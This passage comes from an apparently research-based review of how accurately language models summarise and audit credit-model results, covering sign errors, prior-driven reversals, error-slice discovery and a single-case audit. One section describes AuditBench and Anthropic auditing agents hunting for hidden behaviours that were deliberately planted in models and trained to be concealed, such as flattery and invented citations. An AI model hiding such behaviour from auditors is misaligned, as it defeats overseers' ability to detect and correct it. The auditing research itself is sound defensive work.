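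These figures depended heavily on the prompt. When a shorter prompt gave the same data but less guidance on matters such as rank and sign, sign errors rose from 1–4% to 8–23%. An error rate therefore applies only to a particular combination of language model and prompt, and a bank that changes its prompt would have to measure the rate again.

The most worrying result came from the tables with reversed signs mentioned earlier, in which the researchers also inverted the order of the features. The texts gave between 15% and 31% of the features their original signs, contradicting the table in the prompt. On the German loan data, the share was between 21% and 40%. GPT-4o made no sign errors on the genuine loan tables, but it restored the original signs of 36% of the features in the reversed ones. Its perfect score on the genuine tables was therefore partly due to their matching common sense.

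In the student data, the language models corrected the sign most often for the number of past failed classes, a feature that is hard to present as an advantage. The prompt required them to suggest why each feature had its effect. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues suspect that having to explain an unreasonable table makes a language model more likely to depart from it.

They also tried to detect bad reasons automatically by measuring perplexity, which is how poorly another language model predicts a text. Perplexity usually rose when they made reasons less sensible by hand, but it did not consistently rise in the texts that language models wrote from reversed tables. The models had apparently written reasons that sounded normal, so the wording would not have alerted a reader to the problem.

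Reversing every sign is an extreme test. A real validation table might contain one or two surprising signs among many ordinary ones, and language models might handle those better. Newer models have also long since replaced all four language models in the experiment. Later studies address both points.

### Error rates with newer language models

He and Martens (2026), in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, used the same method on 100 predictions from five datasets, with four features per explanation. They mainly studied systems that check and rewrite a text, but they also reported the accuracy of first drafts. Van den Bulck and colleagues tested five other language models on 400 unfavorable decisions about credit, employment and education, with three features per explanation. The table gives the percentage of correct entries.

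| Study | Language model | Ranks | Signs | Values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and Martens | GPT-5 | 93.0 | 98.0 | 98.8 |
| He and Martens | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 89.5 | 98.3 | 97.8 |
| He and Martens | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 98.0 | 96.8 | 99.0 |
| He and Martens | Mistral Medium 3.1 | 77.0 | 92.8 | 98.3 |
| He and Martens | Llama 3.3 70B | 69.3 | 92.0 | 99.3 |
| Van den Bulck and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.4 | 98.6 | 98.9 |
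| Van den Bulck and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | 90.6 | 94.4 | 99.8 |
| Van den Bulck and colleagues | Mistral Large (December 2025) | 80.5 | 89.7 | 95.0 |
| Van den Bulck and colleagues | GPT-4o mini | 72.5 | 71.2 | 95.5 |
| Van den Bulck and colleagues | Ministral 14B | 72.8 | 76.2 | 92.9 |

The studies used different cases and prompts, so comparisons are safest within a single study. In He and Martens's study, each language model extracted the claims from its own texts and sometimes flagged errors that were not there, so the study's figures may be somewhat too low. Van den Bulck and colleagues used a language model from a different company for this step, checked 100 of its extractions by hand, and found no mistakes in 94 of them.

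All the language models copied values well, but their accuracy on signs varied widely. The two small models in Van den Bulck and colleagues' study got about a quarter of the signs wrong. Small models are cheap and can run on a bank's own computers, which makes them attractive for confidential test results. The leading companies have since released stronger models than any in the table, and these may make fewer errors. But accuracy on signs differed so much between models that a good result for one is little reason to trust another.

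Accuracy per entry also makes texts look more reliable than they are. He and Martens's starting material was a set of 100 explanations from DeepSeek-V3, an older model, in which 90% of ranks, 96% of signs and 99% of values were correct. Even so, 31 of the 100 texts contained at least one error. (The researchers had deliberately chosen the worst of four sets, to leave room for improvement.)

Even a low error rate per statement may be too high for a long report. Suppose a validation report contains 50 statements about whether something raises or lowers risk, and each has a 98.6% chance of being right, the rate Claude Sonnet 4.6 achieved. If the errors were independent, the report would have about a 51% chance of getting at least one direction wrong. Nobody has shown that this error rate holds for reports on whole models.

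He and Martens also tested slightly longer explanations, with eight features instead of four. Rank accuracy fell from 85–91% to 66–78%, depending on which language model extracted the claims, while sign accuracy stayed at about 95%. Part of the fall comes from the scoring, because moving one feature from last place to first makes all eight ranks wrong. Still, a report on a whole model can involve many more than eight findings, and a manager with limited time needs to know which is most serious.

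### Which signs go wrong

The evidence suggests that many errors are not random, so a bank may not be able to remove them by generating several summaries and taking the majority version of each statement. Van den Bulck and colleagues found that in 86% of all sign errors, the text presented a feature that had counted in the person's favor as a reason for the unfavorable decision. They call such statements plausible falsehoods. The two small models described more than half of the favorable features in this way, compared with 3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

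The German loan data contain three natural examples of surprising signs. Having no checking account, having no known savings and having a credit history labeled "critical" all sound bad, but in the cases concerned they lowered the predicted risk. GPT-4o mini never described these signs correctly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 got 6% to 20% of them wrong, although their overall error rates on the same data were only 2% and 7%.

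This answers part of the objection to the reversed tables, because the language models tended to replace surprising attributions even when no one had tampered with them. An average error rate is also the wrong figure for a validator to rely on, because the summary is most likely to get the surprising signs wrong.

The most consistent error occurred with an employment dataset from Saudi Arabia. Having one to five years of work experience always counted in the employee's favor, but GPT-4o mini reversed this in 37 of 39 explanations, on the grounds that greater experience "correlates with stability and commitment". Repeating the request would have done little to expose the mistake, since nearly every version would have contained it. The errors also affect some social groups more than others, because such feature values are more common in those groups.

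He and Martens saw the same pattern in a student dataset, where a lack of family support raised the predicted chance of passing, but the explanation described it as a disadvantage. They list surprising feature effects as one of five causes of unfaithful texts, alongside errors they could not trace to any cause.

Van den Bulck and colleagues identified a second mechanism that doesn't require any prior belief about a feature. For a third of the students predicted to fail, the three most influential features all pointed toward passing, but the researchers still prompted the models to explain the unfavorable decision. Mistral Large and Ministral 14B then presented strengths as risks, for example by telling students who had never failed a class that they had "faced challenges in the past". GPT-4o mini sometimes changed the data as well, telling employees who had received job offers from other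 companies that they had received few.

The same thing could happen in a report on a whole model. If a prompt asks why a credit model fails more often on self-employed borrowers, the language model may invent a cause, because a table of miss rates doesn't contain one. A prompt that asks only what the table shows doesn't require a cause.

### When the data contradict what a language model has learned

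The experiments with attributions cannot fully separate misreading from reliance on prior beliefs, since either can lead to a wrong sign in the text. Wang and Liu (2026), in *The Table Says Otherwise*, designed a test that separates the two better. They took a database of football players, clubs and transfers, and made a second version with the same table structure but with well-known facts changed, such as a club's country or a player's date of birth. They then asked language models matching questions about both versions. The prompt told the models to use only the tables and always included the rows needed for the answer.

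A language model that uses only the tables should do equally well on both versions. GPT-5.4 Mini did equally well on 61 questions that required looking up a single row. On 79 questions that required connecting several tables, its accuracy was 10.1 percentage points lower when the facts were altered. On 74 questions that required comparing, counting or ordering records across tables, it was 18.9 points lower, a difference of 14 questions. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's accuracy on these hardest questions fell by only 5.4 points, from 94.6% to 89.2%. Wang and Liu read the explanations for answers that had changed and found that many cited real-world knowledge instead of the values in the table.

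These were small, fast models, and the prompt did not ask them to reason step by step. Larger models might do better. The subject matter also differs from validation. A language model may have memorized where a famous player was born, but it can only have general expectations about a bank's confidential miss rates, and those might be easier to correct with data.

The effect of difficulty is more relevant to validation reports. It fits the contrast between Geng and colleagues' almost perfect lists and the sign errors in free prose, because copying a list is the easiest task. Reporting that a model misses 45% of defaults among the self-employed requires reading one table cell, while reporting that this weakness has grown since the last review, and more than in other segments, requires combining several tables. Tests with short SHAP tables may therefore underestimate how often prior beliefs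 would affect a full report.

There is also some evidence from financial data that feature names alone can trigger such beliefs. In *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025), language models made their own predictions from financial tables and reported whether each feature had a positive or negative effect. For some important features, they reported a positive effect when SHAP showed that the feature had strongly lowered their predictions. Asking the models for reasons helped only a little. For Gemma 2 9B, a small, now outdated model, agreement with SHAP rose from 50.0% to 57.2%, compared with about 50% for a coin toss.

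The paper attributes these errors to the everyday associations of the feature names. The task differed from summarizing a table because the language models had to describe their own behavior and had no attributions to copy. The result still suggests that language models associate a name such as "debt" with a particular sign, which could compete with the sign in a validation table.

If names are the problem, hiding them might help. Suntharamoorthy, Betten and colleagues tried something similar in *Do LLMs Explain or Remember?* (2026), using a program that had learned to land a simulated spacecraft. They gave language models records of 44 failed landings and asked what had gone wrong. One version of the prompt named the simulation, the well-known Lunar Lander. The other left out the name and reversed the order of the measurements.

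Hiding the name made the explanations by GPT-5 and Llama 3.2 less correct, and those by DeepSeek-R1 more correct. The differences were modest, and GPT-5 graded all the explanations, including its own. All three language models have since been superseded. Knowledge of the simulation may have helped GPT-5 interpret the measurements correctly, so its drop in correctness does not necessarily mean that it ignored the data when it knew the name.

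The less correct explanations also received equal or higher scores for helpfulness and conciseness. A bank that judged summaries only by how helpful they seemed could therefore have chosen the less correct ones.

Neutral labels would involve a similar trade-off in a validation report. If the table referred to self-employed borrowers as "segment 7", a language model could not apply associations from its training about the self-employed, but it also could not explain why the result matters to a bank that plans to lend more to them. A program could put the real names back after the language model has written its draft. It is not yet known whether this would reduce direction errors in reports on credit models, but a bank could easily test it with tables it already has.

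## Experiments in which the language model must find the weakness itself

In most of the experiments so far, the language models received the attributions or table rows they needed. When Geng and colleagues withheld the ranking, some language models did worse than random selection. A bank might still hope a language model could go through a credit model's predictions, or run its own tests, and report weaknesses that nobody had listed.

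Finding a weakness is harder than restating results because there are many candidates to choose from. A loan table with ten attributes of four categories each contains 40 groups defined by one attribute, 720 defined by two and 7,680 defined by three. Checking whether a credit model misses more defaults in a given group takes one calculation, so the hard part is knowing which group to check.

A search can overlook a real weakness or report one that does not exist. Overlooking one usually matters more to an auditor. If a validator reads a false claim that the invented credit model fails on renters, they can calculate the miss rate for renters and drop the claim. But if the report omits the model's failure on the self-employed, nothing in it prompts anyone to calculate the miss rate for that group. False alarms still matter, because each one takes a validator's time and a long list of them can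 make the real finding hard to notice.

### Describing how two models differ

A bank often has to choose between two versions of a model that perform about equally well overall. In *VERBA*, Doda, Javaji and Zhu (2025) had language models describe how such versions differ. They trained pairs of simple models on public data about blood donors, diabetes patients and cars. The two models' accuracy differed by at most 5%, but their predictions differed in 15% to 30% of cases. They gave the language model about 150 cases with both models' predictions and asked it to describe where the predictions diverged, using numerical ranges.

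To score a description, the researchers gave it to a second language model, along with about 75 new cases and the predictions of one of the two models being compared. The second language model then had to predict the other model's outputs. For example, if only model B rejects self-employed applicants with high debts, according to a description, a reader who knows that model A approved such an applicant can infer that model B rejected them.

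The results below are for decision trees, models made of if-then rules, on the blood donor data. The trees in each pair disagreed in 20% to 25% of cases. In half of the rows, the language model also received the trees' rules.

| Language model | Information provided | Correct overall | Correct where trees disagree | Correct where trees agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Cases | 77% | 63% | 81% |
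| GPT-4o | Cases and rules | 88% | 73% | 92% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Cases | 77% | 65% | 81% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Cases and rules | 86% | 70% | 91% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Cases | 83% | 70% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Cases and rules | 90% | 75% | 94% |

The overall figures are less impressive than they look, because a reader who ignored the description and assumed that the trees always agree would be right in 75% to 80% of cases. Without the rules, the descriptions by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did no better.

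That reader would get every disagreement wrong, however, so the last two columns are more informative. Someone with no information could catch more disagreements only by switching answers at random, which would lower accuracy by the same amount where the trees agree. The two columns would then add up to 100%. For GPT-4o they add up to 144% without the rules and 165% with them, so the descriptions did convey some information about the differences.

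The rules helped because a language model can read them directly. For logistic regression and small neural networks, Doda and colleagues supplied the weights instead, and the scores typically rose by at most 3% to 5%. Descriptions of logistic regression models were also less informative on the car data, which have six features and four possible outcomes, and the second language model got only about half of the disagreements right there.

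The score compares predictions with other predictions, not with actual outcomes. It therefore doesn't measure whether either model is right, which is what a validator most needs to know. A description could score perfectly without revealing that both models miss the same defaults.

The score also doesn't measure whether individual statements are correct. In the published excerpts for one pair of models, Claude and GPT-4o describe nearly the same range of feature values. Claude writes that the first model predicts a donation there and the second does not, while GPT-4o writes the opposite. At least one of them must be wrong where the ranges overlap. In Gemini's excerpt, some donors last gave blood less than "-70 months" ago. The researchers had rescaled the data, but the prompt still gave the unit as months. The second language model saw the same rescaled numbers, so the score did not penalize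 a description that would have baffled a human reader.

In another experiment, Doda and colleagues damaged the training data for one model in each pair by reversing the sign of a quarter of one feature's values. For logistic regression, the second language model correctly predicted 82% of the disagreements from GPT-4o's descriptions and 88% from Claude's. The damage resembles a planted weakness, but the scores measure only how well the descriptions conveyed the changed predictions, not whether they identified the damaged feature.

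Random cases may contain few examples of an important difference between two models. Malladi and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Differences Between Model Pairs*, therefore construct artificial cases that show where the models agree and diverge, and have a language model explain them. The explanations were 18% to 24% more faithful than the best alternatives. They also scored 63.5% on a measure of how well human readers could use them to predict real behavior.

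*From Numbers to Narratives* reports that language models given simple prompts often omit critical conditions when describing how two models differ, and that non-experts often cannot detect these omissions. The paper proposes rewriting the explanation repeatedly to make it more complete and concise. In one version, a language model also chooses which further conditions to test.

### Putting groups of errors into words

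Other researchers start from a model's errors. They call a group of cases on which it does much worse than usual an error slice. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) gives a formal definition:

average error in the group > average error overall + ε

The tester chooses the threshold ε. The invented credit model misses 45% of defaults among the self-employed and 20% overall, so the self-employed are an error slice for any ε below 25 percentage points. A person should also be able to understand what the members of the group have in common.

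Some methods cluster the errors first and then have a person or a program describe each cluster. *FailureAtlas* (2025) reports that early methods of this kind often produced incoherent groups that were hard to interpret. Such groups are risky when a language model describes them, because it can write a fluent description of almost any set of errors.

The opposite approach starts with labels for every case and then looks for combinations of labels with many errors. *HiBug2* (2025) notes that the number of combinations quickly becomes very large. The approach suits credit data better than images, because a loan file already contains labels such as employment type and loan purpose.

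*EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combined clustering with a statistical test to find weaknesses in language models that answered questions in mathematics and other subjects. A language model first noted which skill each question required. A clustering program then arranged the skills in a tree, from broad to specific, and the language model named each branch. Finally, a program tested whether the tested model's accuracy on each branch was significantly below a chosen threshold. GPT-4o mini's accuracy, for example, was 75.1% on counting combinations and arrangements but only 49.1% on geometry problems involving trigonometry.

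The tree helps to describe a weakness at the right level of detail. If a model does badly in algebra only because it fails at abstract algebra, the program searches further down the tree instead of reporting "algebra". Similarly, a report on a credit model would be too broad if it listed "borrowers with variable incomes" as the weakness when only the self-employed were affected.

To measure precision and coverage together, Zeng and colleagues invented test results with ten planted weaknesses per dataset. Their method matched the planted weaknesses better than two alternatives for most report lengths. One alternative showed a language model a sample of failures and successes and asked it to suggest weaknesses, much as a validator would by pasting loans into a chatbot. This alternative did worse even though it used part of the scoring procedure to choose its best suggestions. It also needed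 about 20 times as much language-model use as their method to produce 20 weaknesses.

Zeng and colleagues did not correct for the number of branches they tested, so some of the reported weaknesses could be due to chance. They suggest adjusting the threshold to account for this.

Other systems also check a language model's suggestions before reporting them. In *GH-ESD* (2025), a language model suggests possible patterns of failure in image recognition, and a second model checks them against the images. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026), the suggestions are about differences between language models, and only those that pass a test reach the language model that writes the summary. Such checks can remove false alarms, but they can't recover a weakness that the language model didn't suggest.

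People can also do the checking. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) studied errors in detecting toxic comments. Their program chose which errors a person should look at, and it identified the members of several groups with competitive accuracy using only 2% to 10% of the available labels.

### Questions with exact answers

Error rates are estimates from a sample. Gross and Spieker (2026), in *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking*, avoided this problem by using small artificial environments with exact answers. They studied explanations of policies, which are programs that make a series of decisions, such as how much water to release from a dam each day.

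The method, probabilistic model checking, calculates the exact probability of reaching a goal from every state the environment can be in, assuming every later decision is optimal. The seven environments were a slippery grid with holes, the puzzle of ferrying a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river, a puzzle about measuring water with jugs, a delivery task, stock trading, job scheduling and dam control.

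The language models did not write explanations. They answered ten types of question about facts that an explanation would rely on, in a fixed format that a program could grade:

- how likely success is from a given state;
- which action is best, which is worst, and how all actions rank;
- which of two states is more promising, and which is safer;
- whether a state is a bottleneck that every successful route must pass through, which of two states is one, and whether a set of states contains one;
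- whether a set of states contains a dead end, from which the goal is out of reach.

A language model must be able to recognize a dead end to explain reliably why a policy avoided it. Gross and Spieker tested models on up to 20 cases per question type in each environment, favoring the cases they expected to be hardest. Qwen3.5, which reasons step by step, averaged 85%, and Gemma 4 31B averaged 70%. Random answers scored 51%, and the very small Gemma 3 1B scored 43%. On randomly selected cases, Gemma 3 1B scored 55%, no worse than chance, so a test using only those cases would not have revealed how often it answers harder ones wrongly.

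Gross and Spieker report the lowest average scores for finding dead ends in a set of states (59%) and naming the worst action (60%). These averages include the random answers. Finding dead ends was also Qwen3.5's weakest category, with an average of about 76% on the hard cases. Of the ten question types, finding dead ends is the closest to an auditor's task of judging whether anything in a large set is seriously wrong.

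In the scheduling environment, all three language models scored exactly 50% on dead ends. Half of the sets contained one, so a language model could get this score by reporting a dead end in every set or in none. The scores do not distinguish between these cases, so a test for auditors would have to count missed dead ends and false reports separately.

Results also varied greatly between environments. Qwen3.5 scored 99% on the river puzzle and 98% on the water jugs, but 59% on job scheduling, where random answers scored 53%. The two puzzles are famous, so Qwen3.5 may have seen their solutions in training. They also lack the random events that complicate the other environments, which may also help explain the high scores. A bank's confidential credit model would be unfamiliar to a language model, so good results on well-known examples would be weak evidence that the language model can analyze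 it.

### Auditing agents and planted weaknesses

A language model may do better if it can choose its own tests. In *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?* (2025), GPT-4o tried to work out the hidden rules of several kinds of system. It did significantly better when it could choose inputs and see the outputs than when it saw only a fixed set of examples.

The most extensive tests of such agents use language models with planted behaviors. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 of these models. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as inventing citations or deferring to users who are wrong, and further training made it less likely to admit to the behavior. The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It could talk to the target model and, in some versions, use an additional tool. It then made ten guesses about the hidden behavior.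 A run counted as a success if another language model judged at least one guess to be right. The agent had 16 runs per target with each tool.

| Additional tool | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Generates many texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| Has the target write many user messages | 53.2% |
| Provides summaries of earlier automated tests | 30.9% |
| Alters the target's internal workings to make it more honest | 22.3% |

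The agent's success rate varied widely with the behavior it had to find. Without a tool, it discovered a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but deference to mistaken users in only 17 of 64. Success also depended on how the researchers had planted and concealed the behavior. Averaged over all tools, the success rate was 51.3% for the easiest type of target and 22.2% for the hardest.

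One planted behavior resembles a credit model's weakness on a particular group of borrowers. The target gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, and behaved normally with everyone else. Without a tool, the agent rarely noticed this. One tool had the target write many user messages, including some written as if by Anthropic staff. With that tool, the agent identified the behavior in 15 of 16 runs on one target and 14 of 16 on another. A program that calculates a credit model's error rates for every recorded group could similarly help an agent find a weakness.

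The agent also missed behaviors when it had the evidence. Summaries of earlier tests described one target's growing enthusiasm during a conversation, but the agent misread this as flattery. When the agent had to write its own inputs for the tool that continues texts, it didn't use the tool at all in two thirds of the runs. The honesty tool made targets confess to faults they didn't have, and the agent spent its time on those. False alarms can therefore cause misses, in addition to taking time to check.

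Sheshadri and colleagues did not count false alarms in their success rate, so a successful run could include nine wrong guesses out of ten. A validator who received such a list without knowing which guess was right would still have to check all ten.

Repeating the search helps if the agent misses different things each time. With a 35.5% chance of success per run, at least one of five independent runs would find a behavior about 89% of the time. But 35.5% is an average, and the rate for a bank's own model may be much lower. Without a tool, the agent identified one target's bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs. At that rate, five runs would find it about 28% of the time.

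Anthropic's July 2025 post *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports tests of an agent that searched for a hidden goal in a language model. The agent succeeded in 13% of single runs, and it often failed because it fixated on an early idea. Combining the findings of many parallel agents raised the rate to 42%. Only four independent runs would be needed to reach about the same rate if someone could always recognize the correct finding. The parallel agents therefore probably shared some blind spots, or the correct finding got lost among the others.

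The task is much easier when the auditor knows what to look for. Anthropic told a second agent which behavior to test for, and in 88% of runs the agent's tests distinguished models with the planted behavior from models without it. A third agent searched broadly and found 7 of 10 planted behaviors, but a person had to review the many suspicious conversations it produced. That count also excludes false alarms.

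Discarding doubtful findings can shorten such a list. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) describes a system that looks for defects in tests of AI agents. The language model estimates the probability that each defect is real, and the system suppresses defects rated below 0.3. These estimates are not calibrated, so findings rated 0.8 need not be right 80% of the time, and experts still have to judge the findings. An auditor using such a filter should keep the suppressed findings, since they could include a real weakness.

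The detection rates above do not apply directly to credit models. Errors are easier to find in a credit model because they are not concealed and a bank can compare the model's predictions with actual repayments. But researchers planted the behaviors in these experiments, and a weakness that arises by itself may be harder to recognize. The agents also ran on language models that newer ones have since surpassed. A bank can measure the detection rate for its own setup by planting weaknesses in a model or its test results.

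### When the credit model is itself a language model

If a language model makes the credit decisions, the bank could ask it what those decisions depend on. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (AlMarri, Marti and colleagues, 2025) compared such self-explanations with SHAP. The study used about 396,000 LendingClub loans with 21 features, a much larger dataset than Geng and colleagues used. Three small language models, not trained on this data, estimated the probability that each borrower in the test set would repay.

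Their AUROC was 0.67 for Gemma 2 9B, 0.65 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.61 for Qwen 2.5 7B. LightGBM, a conventional model that combines many decision trees, reached 0.73.

The researchers computed SHAP attributions for 250 loans. SHAP needs predictions for many altered versions of each loan, so this took about 440 requests per loan, or 110,000 for each language model. They also asked each language model whether each feature had a positive effect, a negative effect or no effect.

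The published comparison covers two features in detail. For the loan's sub-grade, which is LendingClub's own risk rating, the answers of all three language models agreed with SHAP. For debt relative to income, all three answered that more debt makes repayment less likely, but SHAP showed that high debt raised Gemma 2 9B's estimates of repayment. Six comparisons are too few to estimate an error rate, but the one contradiction shows that a language model can give a sensible account of its credit decisions while doing the opposite.

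The prompt may partly explain this result. It asked whether the language model thought a feature would affect the application positively or negatively, but it contained no loan data and did not ask how the language model had used the feature in its own predictions. The answer may therefore have been a general belief about credit rather than a failed description of the language model's own behavior. In either case, the answer would mislead a bank that used it as an explanation of those predictions.

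The SHAP values are not a perfect reference either. AlMarri and colleagues averaged over only four random orders of revealing the features, and several features carry much the same information. This might explain why LightGBM's predicted chance of repayment, oddly, rose with the interest rate. Riskier borrowers usually pay higher rates, but LightGBM already had each loan's grade and sub-grade as inputs. In all three language models, higher rates lowered the predicted chance of repayment, as expected.

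Like an attribution, even a correct self-explanation would not reveal which borrowers the model gets wrong.

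## Inspection of one credit-risk pipeline

Most of the experiments so far report averages over many cases. In a paper published in August 2026, Pratama and Tseng examined a single case more closely. They built a complete credit-scoring system, had a language model explain its predictions, and compared one explanation with the attributions behind it. They also tested the attributions themselves, so their paper shows both what the language model got wrong and which problems existed before it wrote the explanation.

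### How the pipeline works

The system learned from a public dataset of 32,581 loan applications. *How Data Quality Affects Machine Learning Models for Credit Risk Assessment* (Maurino, 2025) used the same data as a stand-in for real credit records and counted 7,108 defaults, or 21.8%. The features include the applicant's age, income and home ownership, the purpose and size of the loan, any past default on file, and a loan grade from A (lowest risk) to G (highest).

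The credit model is a stacked ensemble, meaning that one model learns to combine the predictions of several others. Here, a neural network combines the predictions of a second neural network and four tree-based models similar to XGBoost. The ensemble's AUROC was 0.9539 on 6,517 applications held back for testing, compared with 0.9396 for the best single model, a random forest. The ensemble missed 364 of 1,422 defaults at the chosen cutoff, only six fewer than the random forest.

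To explain a prediction, the system computes SHAP and LIME attributions, rescales them and averages the two. The prompt lists the four features with the largest averages, which Pratama and Tseng call drivers, with a signed number for the impact of each. It also contains the applicant's data, the predicted probability, the five features that matter most across all applicants and the three to which predictions are most sensitive. The language model's task is to write two or three sentences that name the key factors, compare the case with typical patterns and make a recommendation.

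The language model has 2.7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), which is very small by current standards. It had no special training in following instructions, according to *Phi-2*, Microsoft Research's 2023 post announcing the model.

Pratama and Tseng used greedy decoding, in which the language model always picks the most probable next token (a word or part of a word). As *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains, this involves no random draws, so the same prompt produces the same text as long as the software and hardware behave identically.

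### One explanation, line by line

The applicant in the audited case is 34, earns $92,000 a year, rents a home and has no past default on file. The application is for a $92,000 venture loan, graded B, at 13.5% interest. The ensemble estimated a 94% probability of default.

| Feature | Impact | Effect according to the attributions | Effect according to the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan amount | +0.3297 | Raises risk | Not mentioned |
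| Home ownership (two features) | +0.1179 for the larger | Both raise risk | Raises risk |
| Venture purpose | −0.0720 | Lowers risk | Raises risk |
| Income | −0.0569 | Lowers risk | Raises risk |
| Age | −0.0092 | Lowers risk | Raises risk |

Home ownership appears as two features because the system splits the dataset's single home-ownership column into yes-or-no columns, including one for renting and one for owning. The impacts are averages of rescaled values, so unlike pure SHAP attributions, they may not add up to the prediction.

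The language model wrote five sentences. The first described the risk as high "due to their age, income, and home ownership status". Home ownership did raise the predicted risk, but age and income lowered it. The second sentence gave the venture purpose as another reason for the high risk, but that also lowered the predicted risk.

In the third sentence, the language model wrote that the applicant's income and home ownership were similar to those of other high-risk cases. The prompt included an instruction to compare the applicant with typical patterns, but no other high-risk cases. The only information about other applicants was a list of features that matter in general.

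The fourth sentence calls the venture purpose "a unique factor that sets this case apart", but the loan amount had an impact more than four times as large, in the opposite direction. The fifth sentence recommends watching the borrower's credit history and taking further measures to reduce risk, although the only history given in the case is that the borrower has no past default.

None of the sentences mentions that the applicant wants to borrow a full year's income, which is the largest driver and probably what an experienced loan officer would notice first. The text still gets the overall risk level right and reads like a cautious professional note, so a reader without the table would have little reason to doubt it.

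Pratama and Tseng count three reversed directions, an omitted main driver and one feature, age, that was not among the drivers in the prompt. But if age was not listed, the prompt did not give its sign, and the language model cannot have contradicted it. The audit also covers five other features, while the prompt had room for only four, so one of these was missing too. Judging by the attribution sizes, it was either income or the smaller of the two home-ownership features. The text therefore reversed three computed attributions, but the language model had received only one or two of them.

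The language model also took age from the prompt, which included the applicant's data but not the effect of age on the prediction. Income probably appeared in the prompt at least three times: in the applicant's data, among the features that matter most in general, and among those to which predictions are most sensitive. At most one of these mentions showed whether income raised or lowered the prediction. Repeating a feature's name in a prompt without giving the direction of its effect makes this kind of error more likely.

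### Why the signs may have flipped

Pratama and Tseng attribute the reversals to the language model's priors about credit, such as that high incomes are good, venture loans are speculative and young borrowers are risky. This could explain the error about the venture loan, but not the one about income. A prior that high incomes are good would not have caused a reversal there, because the attribution also counted the $92,000 income in the applicant's favor.

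The explanation is also weak on age. In Maurino's analysis of the dataset, the default rate was somewhat higher among borrowers in their early twenties, and lower and more stable from age 30, so a 34-year-old is not an obviously risky young borrower.

A simpler explanation for all three errors is that the language model had to explain a high risk level and presented every feature it named as a reason for it. The two small models tested by Van den Bulck and colleagues did the same with more than half of the favorable features. If the error rate were one half and the errors were independent, a text that named three favorable features would get all three wrong about one time in eight. The audited text is therefore a bad result for a small language model, but not an extremely unlikely one.

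One case can't settle which of the two explanations is right, but they suggest different remedies. If prior beliefs are the cause, the surprising signs need the most attention. If the language model is just collecting reasons for a verdict, it could get ordinary signs wrong too, and it might help to ask separately for the factors that raised the risk and those that lowered it.

### Three checks on the finished text

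Pratama and Tseng propose three checks to run after the language model has written its text.

| Check | Requirement | Result for the audited text |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Every feature named in the text is among the drivers in the prompt | Fails for age, and possibly for income |
| Direction | Every named feature raises or lowers risk as its attribution indicates | Fails for venture purpose, income and age |
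| Coverage | The text names the driver with the largest impact | Fails, because it omits the loan amount |

Any one of the checks would have blocked this text. Pratama and Tseng recommend that the system replace blocked text with a fixed template and fill in the names and directions of the drivers without a language model.

They describe the checks as automatic and almost free, requiring no further calls to a language model. That is true of the comparison, but a program first has to work out which features a text names and which direction it gives each one. He and Martens used a language model for that step. A simple keyword search would find "income" in the audited text, but it would also have to recognize that "due to" means "raises the risk". It might also flag "credit history" in the recommendation, since the length of the applicant's credit history is a feature in the dataset. A bank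 could avoid some of this by having the language model return a list of features and directions along with its prose, but then someone would have to check that the list matches the prose.

A text can pass the checks and still be inaccurate, as Pratama and Tseng acknowledge. For example, the sentence "The loan amount slightly raised the risk, because people who borrow this much usually have other debts" passes because it names a supplied driver, gets the direction right and includes the most important factor. But "slightly" is wrong and the reason is invented. The checks would also have missed the audited text's unsupported comparison with other high-risk cases.

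The same checks could apply to a report on a whole model. A summary of the invented credit model would have to name only groups that appear in the test results, state correctly whether the model does better or worse on each, and mention the self-employed. Checking only for the most important finding would often be too lenient, because a validation can uncover several serious weaknesses.

### The same wrong answer every time

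Banks have good reason to want repeatable text, since regulators may ask a financial institution to reproduce an AI-driven decision months or years later (*LLM Output Drift*, 2025). Greedy decoding helps but doesn't guarantee identical outputs. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that outputs could still differ depending on the type and number of graphics processors.

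However, repeatability is not evidence of accuracy. In the audited case, it meant that a mistake that might have been occasional appeared in every run. A validator who ran the prompt ten times to check whether the answer was reliable would get ten identical texts, all with the signs reversed.

*DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026) measured how far the two properties can diverge. It gave two automated judges 108 invented banking situations, each governed by an explicit rule, such as the expiry date of an offer. Each judge received every situation three times and had to allow an action, block it or send it for review. One judge was a language model that wrote out its decision, and the other was a commercial service that only picks from a list of categories.

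The service was more consistent than the language model. On average, 98.7% of its answers to a situation were the same, compared with 93.1% for the model. But only 54.5% of the service's answers matched the rule, compared with 82.6% of the model's. In 46 situations, the service gave a wrong answer all three times. Some of these errors would have done little harm, since "block" and "review" both stop the action. The task differs from writing a summary, but the comparison shows that a tool chosen for its consistency can be the less accurate one.

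### When two methods disagree about the evidence

Even if the language model had reported its four drivers perfectly, its text would have been faithful to the attributions but only as good as they were. Pratama and Tseng found several problems with the attributions.

The SHAP and LIME rankings, based on 100 applicants, shared eight of their ten most important features, an overlap of 0.80. Some overlap is expected by chance because the model has only 17 features. Two random lists of ten would share about six on average, and eight or more about 5% of the time.

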